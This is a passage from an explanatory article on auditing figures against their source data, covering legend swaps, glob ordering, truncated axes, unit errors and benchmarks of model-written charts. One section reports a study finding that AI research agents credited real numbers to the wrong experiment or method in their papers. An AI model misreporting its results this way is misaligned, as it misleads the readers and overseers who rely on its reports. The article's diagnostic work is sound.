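# Auditing model-generated plots against their source data

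## From experiment log to published figure

Auditing a plot means checking that its values, labels and scales agree with its source data, the recorded values it should show. A figure that agrees with them is faithful. This check matters in any field that publishes graphs, but it has become more pressing in machine-learning research, where AI models now write many of the scripts that turn experiment results into figures. Unlike someone who writes a plotting script by hand, someone who asks a model for a figure may see only the finished picture and never read the code. In *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 visualization practitioners about their work with AI models. Of these, 17 use the models to design charts, and 13 use them to clean and reshape data. One interviewee's most common problem was "a code that runs but gives some little bit of wrong results".

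### An example in ten numbers

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes (further trains) two copies of a language model, the baseline on a full dataset and the other on a filtered version of it. At training steps 0, 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000, the laboratory sends each model the same 500 harmful requests and counts how many the model obeys. A lower count is better. The numbers in this example are invented.

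| Training step | Baseline, requests obeyed | Baseline, rate | Filtered data, requests obeyed | Filtered data, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 18.0% | 90 | 18.0% |
| 1000 | 71 | 14.2% | 60 | 12.0% |
| 2000 | 63 | 12.6% | 47 | 9.4% |
| 3000 | 59 | 11.8% | 43 | 8.6% |
| 4000 | 57 | 11.4% | 41 | 8.2% |

The published figure plots two lines. Both start at 18.0%; the baseline ends at 11.4% and the other at 8.2%. Most readers will conclude that filtering helped, and few will see the table.

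### The chain

The chain starts with the raw log, the file that the experiment writes as it runs, before anyone selects, averages or renames anything. A grader judges whether the model obeyed each request, and the log records one line per request with the model's name, the training step and the verdict. Two models that each take five tests of 500 requests therefore produce 5,000 lines. A run that crashes leaves lines out, and a run that restarts may write some lines twice. A careless grader also puts wrong verdicts into the log, but that is a fault in the experiment, and the figure can still match the log accurately. Outsiders often cannot get records this detailed. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that, of 24 automated research systems, 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed for a rerun.

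A processing script then reduces the 5,000 lines to a table of ten rates. Such tables are often CSV files (plain text with commas between the columns). The script can introduce defects when it selects lines, groups them or divides counts. For example, if the last test of the filtered-data model stopped after 400 requests and the model obeyed 33 of them, the rate is 8.25%, but a script that always divides by 500 writes 6.6% without an error message.

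The same thing happens with real data. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) examines a dataset of per-country statistics for 2000 to 2012. Adding up energy use by year makes the world's consumption seem to fall sharply in 2012, because many countries have no record for that year. Taking the mean instead makes consumption seem to jump, because the countries with records are all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy. Inconsistent spelling can cause similar errors. In an artificial example from the paper, a filter for category "A" misses the many entries under "a", and merging the two reverses the comparison with category "B".

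The plotting script reads the results table and specifies which columns to plot against each other, in what colour and under what name. It can read the wrong file or column, mislabel a series, or average neighbouring points before drawing them. It can also contain numbers that somebody typed in or that the model made up when the real file failed to load.

When the script runs, a plotting library such as Python's Matplotlib builds a figure object in memory that holds the exact values, label texts and axis limits. The script sets some of these, and the library fills in the rest with defaults that can produce unexpected plots. If the ten rates arrive as text instead of numbers, Matplotlib treats each one as a category and spaces the categories evenly in order of appearance. The example's falling lines then rise, with tick labels that run 18.0, 14.2, 12.6 up the axis. Axis limits that are too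 narrow leave points out of view.

The figure object is the last place in the chain where 8.2 exists as a number that a program can simply look up. The library next turns the object into a rendered image, typically a grid of pixels. If the plotting area is 400 pixels high and covers 0 to 20%, one pixel stands for 0.05 percentage points, and the gap between 8.6% and 8.2% is eight pixels. At this stage a crop can remove an axis label, a legend can cover data, and one line can hide another. (At step 0 the two models' points coincide, so one covers the other even in a faithful figure.)

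The caption comes last, and a person or a model writes it from knowledge of the experiment. It states that the rates are out of 500 requests and that lower is better. If the figure has error bars, the caption should also say what they show, which may be a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, as Gordon and Finch (2014) point out in *Statistician heal thyself*. In the usual workflow, the software doesn't link the caption to the data, so a caption from an earlier draft that mentions 200 requests will stay under the new figure until someone notices.

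A defect can enter at one stage and start to do harm at a later one. McNutt and colleagues give the example of missing values, which may be visible as a gap when a chart shows each value as a dot but invisible once a histogram groups the values into bars. The log is incomplete in both cases. So it helps to trace an error back through the chain before fixing it, because patching the plotting script would leave the bad table in place for the next figure.

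### Misstated data and misleading design

A figure misstates its data when its values, labels or scales disagree with the source data, as with the 6.6% above. A figure can also mislead readers while showing correct data. For example, if a bar chart of the two final rates has an axis that starts at 6%, the baseline's bar is about 2.5 times as tall as the other, although its rate is only 1.4 times as high. A careful reader can still read 11.4% and 8.2% off the axis.

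Wainer (1984), in a well-known catalogue of ways to display data badly, treated accuracy and clarity as separate matters. A chart of the energy data can mislead through its design alone. From 2000 to 2011, average life expectancy rose by 4% and energy use by 30%, but McNutt and colleagues could make the two rises look alike by giving each its own vertical axis and starting the life expectancy axis at 55.

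Misstating the data and misleading the reader are faults that need different checks. Comparing a figure with its source data shows whether it misstates them. Whether it misleads depends partly on the reader's question. McNutt and colleagues note that a badly chosen aspect ratio may distort a judgement about correlation but hardly bother someone looking for the highest point. A smoothed line is a borderline case because it shows averages in place of the recorded values. This is fine if they are identified as averages in the label or caption, but it is a misstatement if the reader takes them for the measurements.

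### Why looking at a plot is not enough

A person can't confirm that a figure is faithful to its source data by looking at the figure alone. Looking can reveal problems such as a rate above 100%, a missing line or a jumbled axis, and any of these is reason enough to stop. But the absence of such problems proves little, since very different data can produce the same picture. McNutt and colleagues demonstrated this with a bar chart in which sales in one group look reliably higher than in another. The same two bars could come from sound data, one outlier, a repeated value that may be an entry error, or a sample too small and variable to support any conclusion.

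A wrong figure can also look as good as the right one. If the two names in the example are swapped, the chart still has two smooth, falling lines, but it now shows that filtering made the model worse. The 6.6% point is even harder to spot, because it continues a downward trend and agrees with what the laboratory hoped to find. McNutt and colleagues use the word "mirage" for a chart that seems to support a message at first glance but doesn't on closer examination. They exclude charts that fail to draw or are visibly broken, since those don't mislead anyone. The remaining errors are hard to catch at a glance, including for an AI reviewer that receives only the image.

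Practitioners nevertheless often check by eye. Of the 18 people whom Spivak and colleagues interviewed, eight look for visible errors in a model's output. Five check a few individual values, five check summary statistics such as the minimum and maximum, and three compare the result with the raw data. The sample is small, and some interviewees may do more than they mentioned, so these counts do not show how common each check is across the profession.

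### What DeepChart measured

In *DEEPCHART*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how far a chart's appearance can diverge from its data when a model handles every step. The DeepChart benchmark, published in August 2026, is a fixed set of 1,482 test tasks, each pairing source material with a request for a chart. The Academic tasks use scientific papers, the Finance tasks use companies' annual filings, and the Ecosystem tasks use page images of reports on markets and startups. There are 724 distinct requests, and those in Academic and Finance recur with different amounts of surrounding text.

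The benchmark splits the job into extracting, deriving and drawing. A model first writes a Python script that records the source values it found in the document and calculates the quantities for the chart, such as ratios or changes between years. In a separate call, the model receives the resulting file and writes code to draw the chart. This gives four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Execution is the share of tasks in which the drawing code produces a valid image.
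- The source-value score compares the extracted numbers with a reference that human experts prepared. It is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's numbers that match the reference and R is the share of the reference numbers that the model found. A match allows a relative error of at most 0.01%.
- The derived-value score applies the same formula to the calculated quantities.
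- The appearance score is the share of yes/no questions about the finished chart that a vision model answers with yes, for instance whether one condition's bar is taller than another's. A chart that fails to run scores 0.

The table gives averages over the eight models in each setting.

| Setting | Execution | Source values | Derived values | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, needed data only | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
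| Academic, with full paper | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Finance, needed tables only | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Finance, with nearby text | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Finance, full filings (50 tasks) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Ecosystem, page images | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The Academic tasks show the split most clearly. Given only the data it needed, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.79 on source values and 0.23 on derived values. Its appearance score was 0.60, but that includes zeros for the 23% of charts that never ran. The charts that did run passed about 78% of the questions about their appearance, so someone looking through them would have had little reason to suspect the calculations.

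It is harder to tell how bad the calculations were, because the matching rule, as Tang and colleagues describe it, makes no allowance for units or rounding. A model that records 0.082 where the reference has 8.2 gets no credit. A related oddity is that derived values in the Ecosystem row scored higher than the source values they supposedly rest on, probably because some models reached correct results without recording every number they used. But the rule also ignores names, so a model that swapped the two series in the harmful-requests example would get full marks for its values, and only the questions about appearance could catch the mistake. Tang and colleagues call the two data scores approximate.

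The plotting code can also fail to produce a valid chart. On the same data, two proprietary models succeeded in 74% of cases when they wrote Python and 96% when they wrote HTML. When free to choose the language, the eight models in the text settings wrote Python in 1,591 of 1,600 trials.

These error rates don't carry over to plotting a clean log. DeepChart's tasks start from long documents, with text inputs averaging about 220,000 tokens (word fragments) and reports averaging 218 pages, while the plotting script in the example only has to read ten numbers from a tidy file. The Academic tasks that supply only the needed data are closer, with a median input of 1,800 tokens, but many still require statistical work before plotting. The models also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and they ran at low reasoning effort where that setting existed. I expect current models to do much better on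 a ten-row table.

### How often people get it wrong

Human-made figures are an imperfect standard. In a detailed analysis of every graph in one volume of the journal *Science*, reported in 1984, the statistician William Cleveland found errors in 30%. The 2022 paper *Misleading graphs in context* repeats that number and cites a later study that found 31% of the graphs in a leading US medical journal ambiguous. Thirty years after Cleveland, Gordon and Finch rated 97 graphs from top journals in statistics and applied science and judged nearly 40% of them poor. The statisticians' graphs were not noticeably better than those from applied science.

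These percentages measure different things, so they don't show a trend from 30% to 40%. Gordon and Finch judged whether graphs show data clearly, simply and on comparable scales, which is mostly a matter of design. Cleveland counted errors, but only those visible in print, such as a missing label. Inspecting a published graph would not reveal a wrong average that looks normal. Neither survey measured the share of published figures that disagree with their own raw logs, so that share could be well below 30% or above it.

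## Swapped legends and missing or exchanged series

A plotted series gets its values from a file but often gets its name from typed text, and the plotting library doesn't check that they match. Swapping the two names in the harmful-requests example makes the line labelled "Baseline" end at 8.2% and the line labelled "Filtered data" end at 11.4%. All ten plotted values are still correct, but the baseline now looks 3.2 percentage points safer than the other model when it is actually 3.2 points less safe.

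Several common checks miss the swap in this figure. Some of Spivak and colleagues' interviewees check the minimum and maximum, but these are 8.2% and 18.0% with or without the swap. Checking that every plotted value appears in the results table also misses it, as does reading the "Baseline" line at step 0, where both models start at 18.0%. But at step 4000 that line is at 8.2%, while the table has 11.4% for the baseline. At 0.05 percentage points per pixel, as before, those values are 64 pixels apart, so a rough reading is enough to detect the swap if it is taken where the models differ.

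### Labels matched by position

Suppose the laboratory keeps each model's rates in a separate file, `baseline.csv` or `filtered.csv`. A short script to plot them might look like this:

```python
import glob
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

fig, ax = plt.subplots()
for path in glob.glob("results/*.csv"):
    run = pd.read_csv(path)
    ax.plot(run["step"], run["rate"])
ax.legend(["Baseline", "Filtered data"])
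fig.savefig("rates.png")
```

The `glob` call returns the files whose names match the pattern, and the loop draws one line for each. Matplotlib then assigns the two names in the `legend` call to the lines in the order they were drawn. The labels are correct if `baseline.csv` comes first in the list and swapped if `filtered.csv` does, and the script finishes without an error either way.

Matplotlib's documentation discourages this form of the call because the link between lines and names is "only implicit by their order and can easily be mixed up". Matplotlib also applies the list to every plotted item that can have a legend entry, not just the lines the programmer had in mind. If the script draws the baseline, then a shaded band for its uncertainty, then the filtered-data model, the band gets the name "Filtered data" and the model gets no name.

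A missing file can also cause a swap. When the numbers of lines and names differ, Matplotlib ignores the extras. So if `baseline.csv` is missing, the script draws only the filtered-data model, labels it "Baseline" and drops the second name. The figure looks like a tidy plot of one model.

According to Python's documentation, the file system determines whether `glob` results are sorted. A script that needs the files in order can therefore work on its author's computer but fail on a colleague's.

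This happened with published scripts for calculations related to nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique chemists use to identify molecules. University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019) recounts that the graduate student Yuheng Luo was verifying another group's results and found that they changed with the operating system. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* traces the difference to the order in which `glob` returned the input files. One of the original authors said the scripts had worked six years earlier because the operating system sorted the files properly.

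Philip Williams, a professor on the Hawaiʻi team, estimated that the bug may have affected 150 to 160 studies, though he said the deviation was not massive. Most researchers had not reported their operating system, so there was no easy way to tell which results were wrong. The bug affected calculations rather than legends, but the plotting script above relies on file order in the same way.

Python developers then discussed whether `glob` should always sort its results, in the forum thread *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*. One of them measured a worst-case slowdown of only about 4%, but the developers left the function unchanged. Sorting would not have made it safe for scripts to pair two lists of files by position, because one missing file shifts all the later pairs. One participant suggested looping over one set of files and building each partner file's name from the current file's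 name.

### A repaired script

The same idea works for a plot. In this version, a short key identifies each model and determines its file, colour and label:

```python
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

names = {"baseline": "Baseline", "filtered": "Filtered data"}
colours = {"baseline": "tab:blue", "filtered": "tab:orange"}

fig, ax = plt.subplots()
for model in names:
    run = pd.read_csv(f"results/{model}.csv")
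    ax.plot(run["step"], run["rate"],
            color=colours[model], label=names[model])
ax.legend()
fig.savefig("rates.png")
```

The `label` argument attaches a name to each line as the script draws it, and `legend()` without a list collects those names. Changing the order of the models now changes only the order of the legend entries. If `baseline.csv` is missing, pandas (the library that reads the tables) stops with an error, and no other file can take its place. The automatic legend still leaves out any label that starts with an underscore, so a run called `_baseline` would appear in the plot without a legend entry.

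Sometimes another package has drawn the lines and given them names unsuitable for publication. Matplotlib's *Legend guide* shows how to replace these names using a dictionary that maps each old name to its new one. An unexpected name then causes an error, whereas a hand-typed list of labels would give it the next label in the list.

The repaired script still relies on the file names. If somebody saved the filtered-data model's rates as `baseline.csv`, the swap would return. It is safer to store the model's name in a column of each file and have the script stop if the column doesn't match the key. If a script passes this column as the `hue` argument in seaborn, a plotting library built on Matplotlib, seaborn takes both the grouping and the legend text from it. Adding a typed list of labels afterwards would bring back the original problem.

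### Sorting, bars and colours

Wrapping the `glob` call in `sorted()` makes the order the same on every computer, but that order may still be wrong. Python sorts text character by character, so `run_10` comes before `run_2`. With ten runs, the order is 1, 10, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. If the typed labels go from "Run 1" to "Run 10", only the first is correct. Run 10 is labeled "Run 2", run 2 is labeled "Run 3", and run 9 is labeled "Run 10". With only nine runs, the same script would label them all correctly. Writing the numbers as `run_02` and `run_10` fixes the order, but building each label from its file name means the labels don't depend on the order.

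A similar reordering can happen when a script groups the rows of a table. By default, the pandas function `groupby` sorts the group names, so if a table lists a model called "original" above one called "filtered", a loop over the groups receives "filtered" first. The labels are then swapped if the script takes them from a list in the table's order instead of using the name that comes with each group.

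A bar chart can mislabel its bars when a script sorts the heights but not the names. If the tick labels for the two final rates are "Baseline" and "Filtered data", sorting the rates from low to high puts 8.2%, the filtered-data rate, above the label "Baseline". Calling `sort_values()` on a pandas series indexed by model name avoids this because it moves each name with its value. Python's built-in `sorted()` returns only the numbers, so the names keep their original order.

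A series can also change colour from one figure to the next. By default, Matplotlib assigns colours in drawing order, starting with blue, orange and green. Suppose one figure shows the baseline in blue, the filtered-data model in orange and a third model in green. If the next figure omits the baseline, the filtered-data model becomes blue and the third model orange. A legend made for that figure will still be correct, but readers may remember the old colours, a legend shared between the two figures will be wrong for one of them, and a caption that mentions "the orange line" will refer to a different model. Seaborn normally assigns its default colours to text categories in order of first appearance, so dropping a category can have the same effect. A fixed dictionary of colours, like the one in the repaired script, prevents this in both libraries.

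### What exposes each fault

Swapped labels and swapped data can produce the same error in a figure. Labels are swapped when the plotting script attaches the wrong names to values from a correct results table. With swapped data, the values change places before plotting, for example when the processing script writes the baseline's rates into the other model's rows. The table below lists the evidence that exposes each of these faults, along with a dropped series and a missing legend.

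| Fault | Appearance of the figure | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Complete, with the wrong name on each line | A value read under one name differs from that name's row in the results table |
| Swapped data | Complete, with the wrong values under each name | The results table agrees with the figure, but rates recalculated from the raw log do not |
| Dropped series | One line or bar too few | The raw log contains a model that the figure object lacks |
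| Missing legend | Lines without names | The image itself; matching each line's values to the source data recovers the names |

Comparing the figure with the results table by name will always reveal a swapped legend, but it can miss swapped data. The raw log can show which data belongs to which model because each line names the model. If the test program loaded the wrong model and recorded the wrong name, the log will be wrong too, and the evidence has to come from the experiment's configuration.

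The figure object is more reliable than the image for detecting a dropped series. One line in an image can mean that the script drew only one model, or that two models had identical results and one line covers the other. If two lines overlap, the figure object contains both. The figure object is less convenient for detecting swapped labels in the faulty script, because the typed list of labels changes the legend text without naming the lines. A program that checks the figure must therefore match each legend entry to a plotted line by colour or style before comparing values.

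A missing legend is usually the least deceptive of the four, since readers can see that something is absent. Matplotlib issues a warning when a script asks for an automatic legend and none of the lines has a label, although the warning may go unread if a model runs the script. The greater risk is that somebody repairs the figure from memory, guesses wrongly which line is which, and produces a swapped legend.

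### Legend errors in early model-written charts

Models made errors of this kind in early tests of chart generation. *VisEval* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 2,524 written requests for charts based on 146 databases. When one request about ships called for a count, Gemini-Pro plotted their total tonnage and left cargo ships out of the legend. GPT-3.5 put the legend outside the visible area. Other charts had no legend or included a variable that didn't belong.

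Chen and colleagues also criticised earlier automatic checks that compared the values along the two axes and ignored colour. Such a check could approve a chart that used one colour for two categories. VisEval instead saved each chart as an SVG, a format that describes shapes and text, so a program can recover the axes, values and legend. GPT-4's Matplotlib charts failed the data check in 11% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 19%. Those failures include wrong columns and wrong calculations, and the benchmark has no separate automatic check for legends. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

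### Real numbers attributed to the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) looked for a closely related error in papers written by AI agents. The papers were submissions to Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the benchmark's integrity check, and commentary on such failures often attributes them to invented results. The study examined whether unsupported numbers were invented or came from the wrong place in the agents' own files.

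The annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They compared each number and its surrounding text with the result files, looking for the same value for the same model, experiment and measure. They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| Present in the files, but from the wrong source | 47 |
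| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values in the wrong place. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, and after weighting for that, the share was 81%. The two annotators belonged to the research team, but they worked separately on 48 of the numbers and agreed on the label for 94% of them.

Some of these errors resemble a swapped legend, with a value in the text credited to the wrong method or condition. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from the baseline run. Another gave an error of 0.144 for a control condition when it belonged to a different arm of the experiment. The 47 cases also include standard deviations presented as means, single runs as averages, and a timing of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not count these patterns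 separately, so the 81% is not the share of numbers assigned to the wrong model.

Checking only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. The same weakness affects a figure check that compares values without names. To avoid it, the researchers built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that identify a matching entry in the files. If C is the first set of words and E the second, the score is

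|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share, and the denominator reduces the score when the descriptions are long and general. In one submission, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, below the threshold of 0.12. The checker also tries up to ten slightly altered values and approves the original only if none of them scores as well.

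The checker approved 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators considered 78 of those traceable. It failed to approve about half of the traceable results, so a number without approval needs a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same excerpts as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable results but accepted 19 of the 47 results from the wrong source.

The study took its numbers from the text and tables of the papers' LaTeX files and did not examine figures, so it doesn't measure how often agents put the wrong name on a line or bar. It recommends inserting values directly from result files instead of retyping them, but this would not fix a legend whose names are matched to the series by position, unless the names also came from those files.

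## Axis ranges, units and labels

A script can get a figure's axis range or axis label wrong even when it names every line correctly and every value in the figure object matches the results table. The range determines how large a difference looks, and the label identifies what the numbers measure, so an error in either can mislead readers.

### Truncated axes and the lie factor

Suppose the laboratory in the harmful-requests example draws its two final rates as bars, 11.4% for the baseline and 8.2% for the filtered-data model. If the value axis starts at 8%, the bars span 3.4 and 0.2 percentage points, so the baseline bar is 17 times as tall as the other even though its rate is only 1.39 times as high.

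Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on graphics, proposed a measure of this kind of exaggeration. His lie factor is the relative effect drawn divided by the relative effect in the data. For two values v₁ and v₂ drawn as bars of heights h₁ and h₂, it is

(|h₂ − h₁| / h₁) / (|v₂ − v₁| / v₁)

The drawn effect from the smaller bar to the larger is (3.4 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 16, an increase of 1,600%. The effect in the data is (11.4 − 8.2) / 8.2 = 0.39, an increase of 39%. Dividing 16 by 0.39 gives a lie factor of about 41. Bars drawn from zero have a lie factor of 1.

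When truncation is the only distortion, the formula becomes much simpler. Cutting the same amount off both bars leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it cancels out. If the axis starts at b, the lie factor is v₁ / (v₁ − b), which grows very quickly as b approaches the smaller value:

| Axis starts at | Bar heights | Ratio of heights | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4 and 8.2 | 1.39 | 1 |
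| 4% | 7.4 and 4.2 | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| 6% | 5.4 and 2.2 | 2.45 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 3.4 and 0.2 | 17 | 41 |

The simpler formula also shows that the lie factor depends on which value is used as v₁. If v₁ is the baseline's 11.4%, so that the chart shows a fall instead of a rise, the lie factor for an axis starting at 8% is only 3.4. Anyone who reports a lie factor should therefore say which value they used as v₁. The ratio of heights doesn't have this problem.

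*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of two tax rates. The second bar is six times as tall as the first, although the second rate is only 1.13 times as high, which gives a lie factor of about 38.

### What truncation does to readers

The axis labels on such a chart are usually correct, so a careful reader could ignore the bar heights and compare the numbers. Correll and colleagues tested whether people do. In their first experiment, 40 people recruited online each rated 48 simple bar or line charts on a five-point scale for how different the values were or how quickly they changed. The axes started at 0, 25 or 50%. Starting at 25% instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting at 50% raised it further. Bars and lines showed no significant difference.

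The second experiment tested two warnings on bar charts, a visible break in the axis and bars and a fade at the foot of each bar to suggest that it continued downwards. Neither reliably reduced the exaggeration among the 32 participants. In the third, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving their rating. Truncating the axis didn't make them misjudge the change between the two values, but it still led them to rate the change as more severe.

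Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found that truncation misled 83.5% of participants across five studies. The effect persisted after the researchers explained truncation to them. PhD students were susceptible too, though those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when they had no warning. People who scored well on a graph literacy test were no less affected than the rest.

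*Misleading graphs in context* reports less worrying results from an experiment with line graphs and a representative sample of the US population. Truncation changed people's estimates of percentages, but that effect disappeared once the analysis took graph literacy into account, and the story around a graph affected their decisions more than its axis did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because estimating a percentage, or making a decision with a story to go on, is a different task from rating how big a difference looks. Skimming a results figure is probably more like the rating task.

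In interviews for *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, many vocational students mentioned that a bar chart's axis didn't start at zero, but only a few said that this exaggerated the difference between the bars. Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues compared four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated axes. All four helped, but showing an accurate version of the chart helped most, and a smaller effect remained a week later. An auditor who finds a truncated bar chart should therefore redraw it from zero instead of adding a warning to the caption.

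### Why line charts are different

Many writers on graphics accept line charts whose vertical axis doesn't start at zero, and Correll and colleagues collect their arguments. Alberto Cairo notes that a bar shows its value through its length, while a line uses position and angle. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue that a bar's ink should be proportional to its value, but that this rule doesn't apply to a line because its amount of ink carries no meaning. Tufte advises against extending a time series' vertical axis to zero if the added empty space hides changes in the data.

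Starting an axis at zero can also mislead. The magazine *National Review* shared a chart of global temperature with an axis starting at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which flattened decades of warming into an almost level line. Zero on that scale is arbitrary. Share prices do have a meaningful zero, but investors care about small changes that an axis starting at zero would hide.

The experiments weaken Cairo's claim that a higher baseline doesn't distort position and angle, because participants saw exaggerated differences in lines just as they did in bars. The argument from purpose still holds, since a chart's designer has to decide what size of change matters. Correll and colleagues themselves reject a rule that every chart must include zero. The journalist Chad Skelton is stricter and would start most line charts at zero unless zero is arbitrary or the full axis would hide a small but important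 change.

*Introducing hat graphs* recommends that charts without bars use a value axis spanning about 1.5 standard deviations of the data, so that effects psychologists consider large also look large. This rule works badly for the harmful-requests example. Each request has a yes-or-no outcome, and at a rate of about 10% the standard deviation is 30 percentage points. The axis would span 45 points, and the final gap of 3.2 points would take up 7% of its height. That is a small effect by the conventions of psychology, but a laboratory with millions of users may consider it important.

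A narrow axis range also magnifies noise. With 500 requests per model, the 95% margin of error on the final gap is about 3.7 points if the two sets of results are independent. The margin is probably somewhat smaller because both models received the same requests. An axis from 8% to 18% suits the line chart as long as error bars show this uncertainty. Without them, readers may mistake noise for a trend.

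Chiacchia (2021), in *Misleading Visualizations in Social and Personality Psychology*, found that truncated axes were more common in line graphs than in bar graphs, and that the truncation averaged 49%.

### Clipped axes and separate panels

A clipped axis hides some of the data, whereas a truncated axis omits only empty space below it. Clipping can happen if somebody sets the range to 9–19% for a figure showing only the baseline, then adds the filtered-data model. That model's last two rates, 8.6% and 8.2%, fall below the range, so its line leaves the plot halfway between steps 2000 and 3000 and the run seems to have stopped early.

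Matplotlib normally adjusts the axis range to fit the data, but it stops doing so once a script sets the limits, and it doesn't warn the user when later points fall outside them. Clipping is harder to notice in bars than in lines, because a clipped bar still looks complete. If the value axis ends at 8% and both models' results are higher, both bars reach the top and the results look identical.

Points clipped by the axis limits remain in the figure object, so a program can find them by comparing each plotted value with those limits. But some scripts remove extreme values before plotting, and an auditor can then find the missing points only by comparing the figure with the results table or raw log.

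Fitting each panel's axis range to its own data can mislead readers who compare panels. If the laboratory gives each model its own panel, Matplotlib by default also gives each panel its own range. The baseline's fall from 18.0% to 11.4% then fills the same share of its panel as the other model's fall from 18.0% to 8.2%. The two lines end at the same height, so a reader who doesn't compare the tick labels will see no benefit from filtering. Setting `sharey=True` gives the panels a common range, which is the right choice when readers need to compare levels, though it can flatten a panel whose values are much smaller than the others.

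### Numbers and dates stored as text

Matplotlib spaces text categories evenly in order of first appearance, as with the jumbled rates in the first section. On the horizontal axis, the result can look normal. If the training steps 0, 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000 are passed as text, the chart happens to be correct because they are already in order and evenly spaced. If the laboratory instead tests at steps 0, 100, 1000 and 4000, the first 100 steps take up as much width as the last 3,000, and a steep early improvement looks gradual.

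A text axis can also hide a missing test. If neither model has a result for step 2000, the axis goes straight from 1000 to 3000 without leaving a gap. If only the baseline lacks that result and the script plots the baseline first, Matplotlib adds "2000" after "4000" when it plots the second model. The second model's line then runs to the far right and doubles back, which makes the fault obvious.

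A single stray entry, such as "crashed", or percent signs after the numbers will make pandas read a whole column as text. Converting the column with `pd.to_numeric` before plotting prevents this, since the function stops with an error on any entry it can't convert. With `errors="coerce"`, however, it silently replaces the entry with a missing value.

Dates are especially prone to being plotted as text, which spaces them evenly whatever the gaps between them. Dates written as 2026-03-01 still sort correctly, but month names sort alphabetically, which puts April before January. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Dutch official statistics and found that they often mishandled a column of dates. Because the column stored its periods as text, some charts had disordered, unevenly spaced axes. Other scripts crashed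 when they tried to convert the unusual date format, which is the better outcome because no faulty figure gets published.

### Wrong units and quantities

The simplest unit error is confusing fractions with percentages. If the results table stores the final rates as 0.114 and 0.082 and the script labels the axis "Requests obeyed (%)", the figure understates both rates by a factor of 100. The lines keep their shape, so the error is visible only in the tick labels. Matplotlib's percent formatter can cause the same error. By default it treats 100 as 100%, so it labels a fraction of 0.1 as 0.1% unless the script sets the formatter's `xmax` to 1.

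Mixing percentages and fractions in one chart can produce a false result that looks impressive. Suppose the baseline's file contains percentages and the filtered-data file contains fractions. On an axis from 0 to 20%, the filtered-data line ends at 0.082, less than two pixels above the bottom of the 400-pixel plot, and the model seems to refuse almost everything. Someone who hoped that filtering would work might not question it. But both models should start at 18.0%, so comparing their first points would reveal the error.

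Changes in a percentage can also be ambiguous. The fall from 11.4% to 8.2% is 3.2 percentage points, or 28% of the baseline's rate, and the label "Reduction (%)" could mean either. Specialists also confuse the two. Correll and colleagues describe the tax rise in the Fox News chart as "a 4.6% increase", but a ratio of 1.13 means the rate rose by 13%, or 4.6 percentage points. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the 2026 launch page for that model, gives some gains in percentage points but also places the model "within 0.5%" of another's peak score on a coding benchmark, which could mean half a percentage point or half a percent of that score.

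The horizontal axis can also show the wrong quantity. Training curves are often plotted against steps, but one step may process different numbers of tokens in different runs. If the baseline processes a million tokens per step and the filtered-data model processes half a million, the second model at step 4000 has processed only as many tokens as the baseline at step 2000. Comparing them by step gives a gap of 3.2 points. Comparing them at two billion tokens gives 12.6% against 8.2%, a gap of 4.4 points. Both comparisons are legitimate, but plotting steps under the label "Tokens" would overstate the filtered-data model's training relative to the baseline by a factor of two.

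An accurate label sometimes leaves out how the quantity was measured. According to a footnote to one benchmark chart on the Opus 5 page, the older Opus 4.8 took over whenever a safety filter blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5. The scores labeled Opus 5 and Fable 5 therefore come partly from Opus 4.8, which the legend doesn't show.

Anthropic replaced another launch chart because of its method. *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, by Schmalbach, describes a plot of cost against performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The first version showed Claude Sonnet 5 lagging behind Opus 4.8. Anthropic later substituted a more favourable chart and recorded the change on the launch page, saying that the original had used a simpler method than its standard one and underestimated the model. An auditor would have needed to know which settings produced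 the numbers to find this problem, since the points in the first chart could match its results table exactly.

### Bars that contradict their labels

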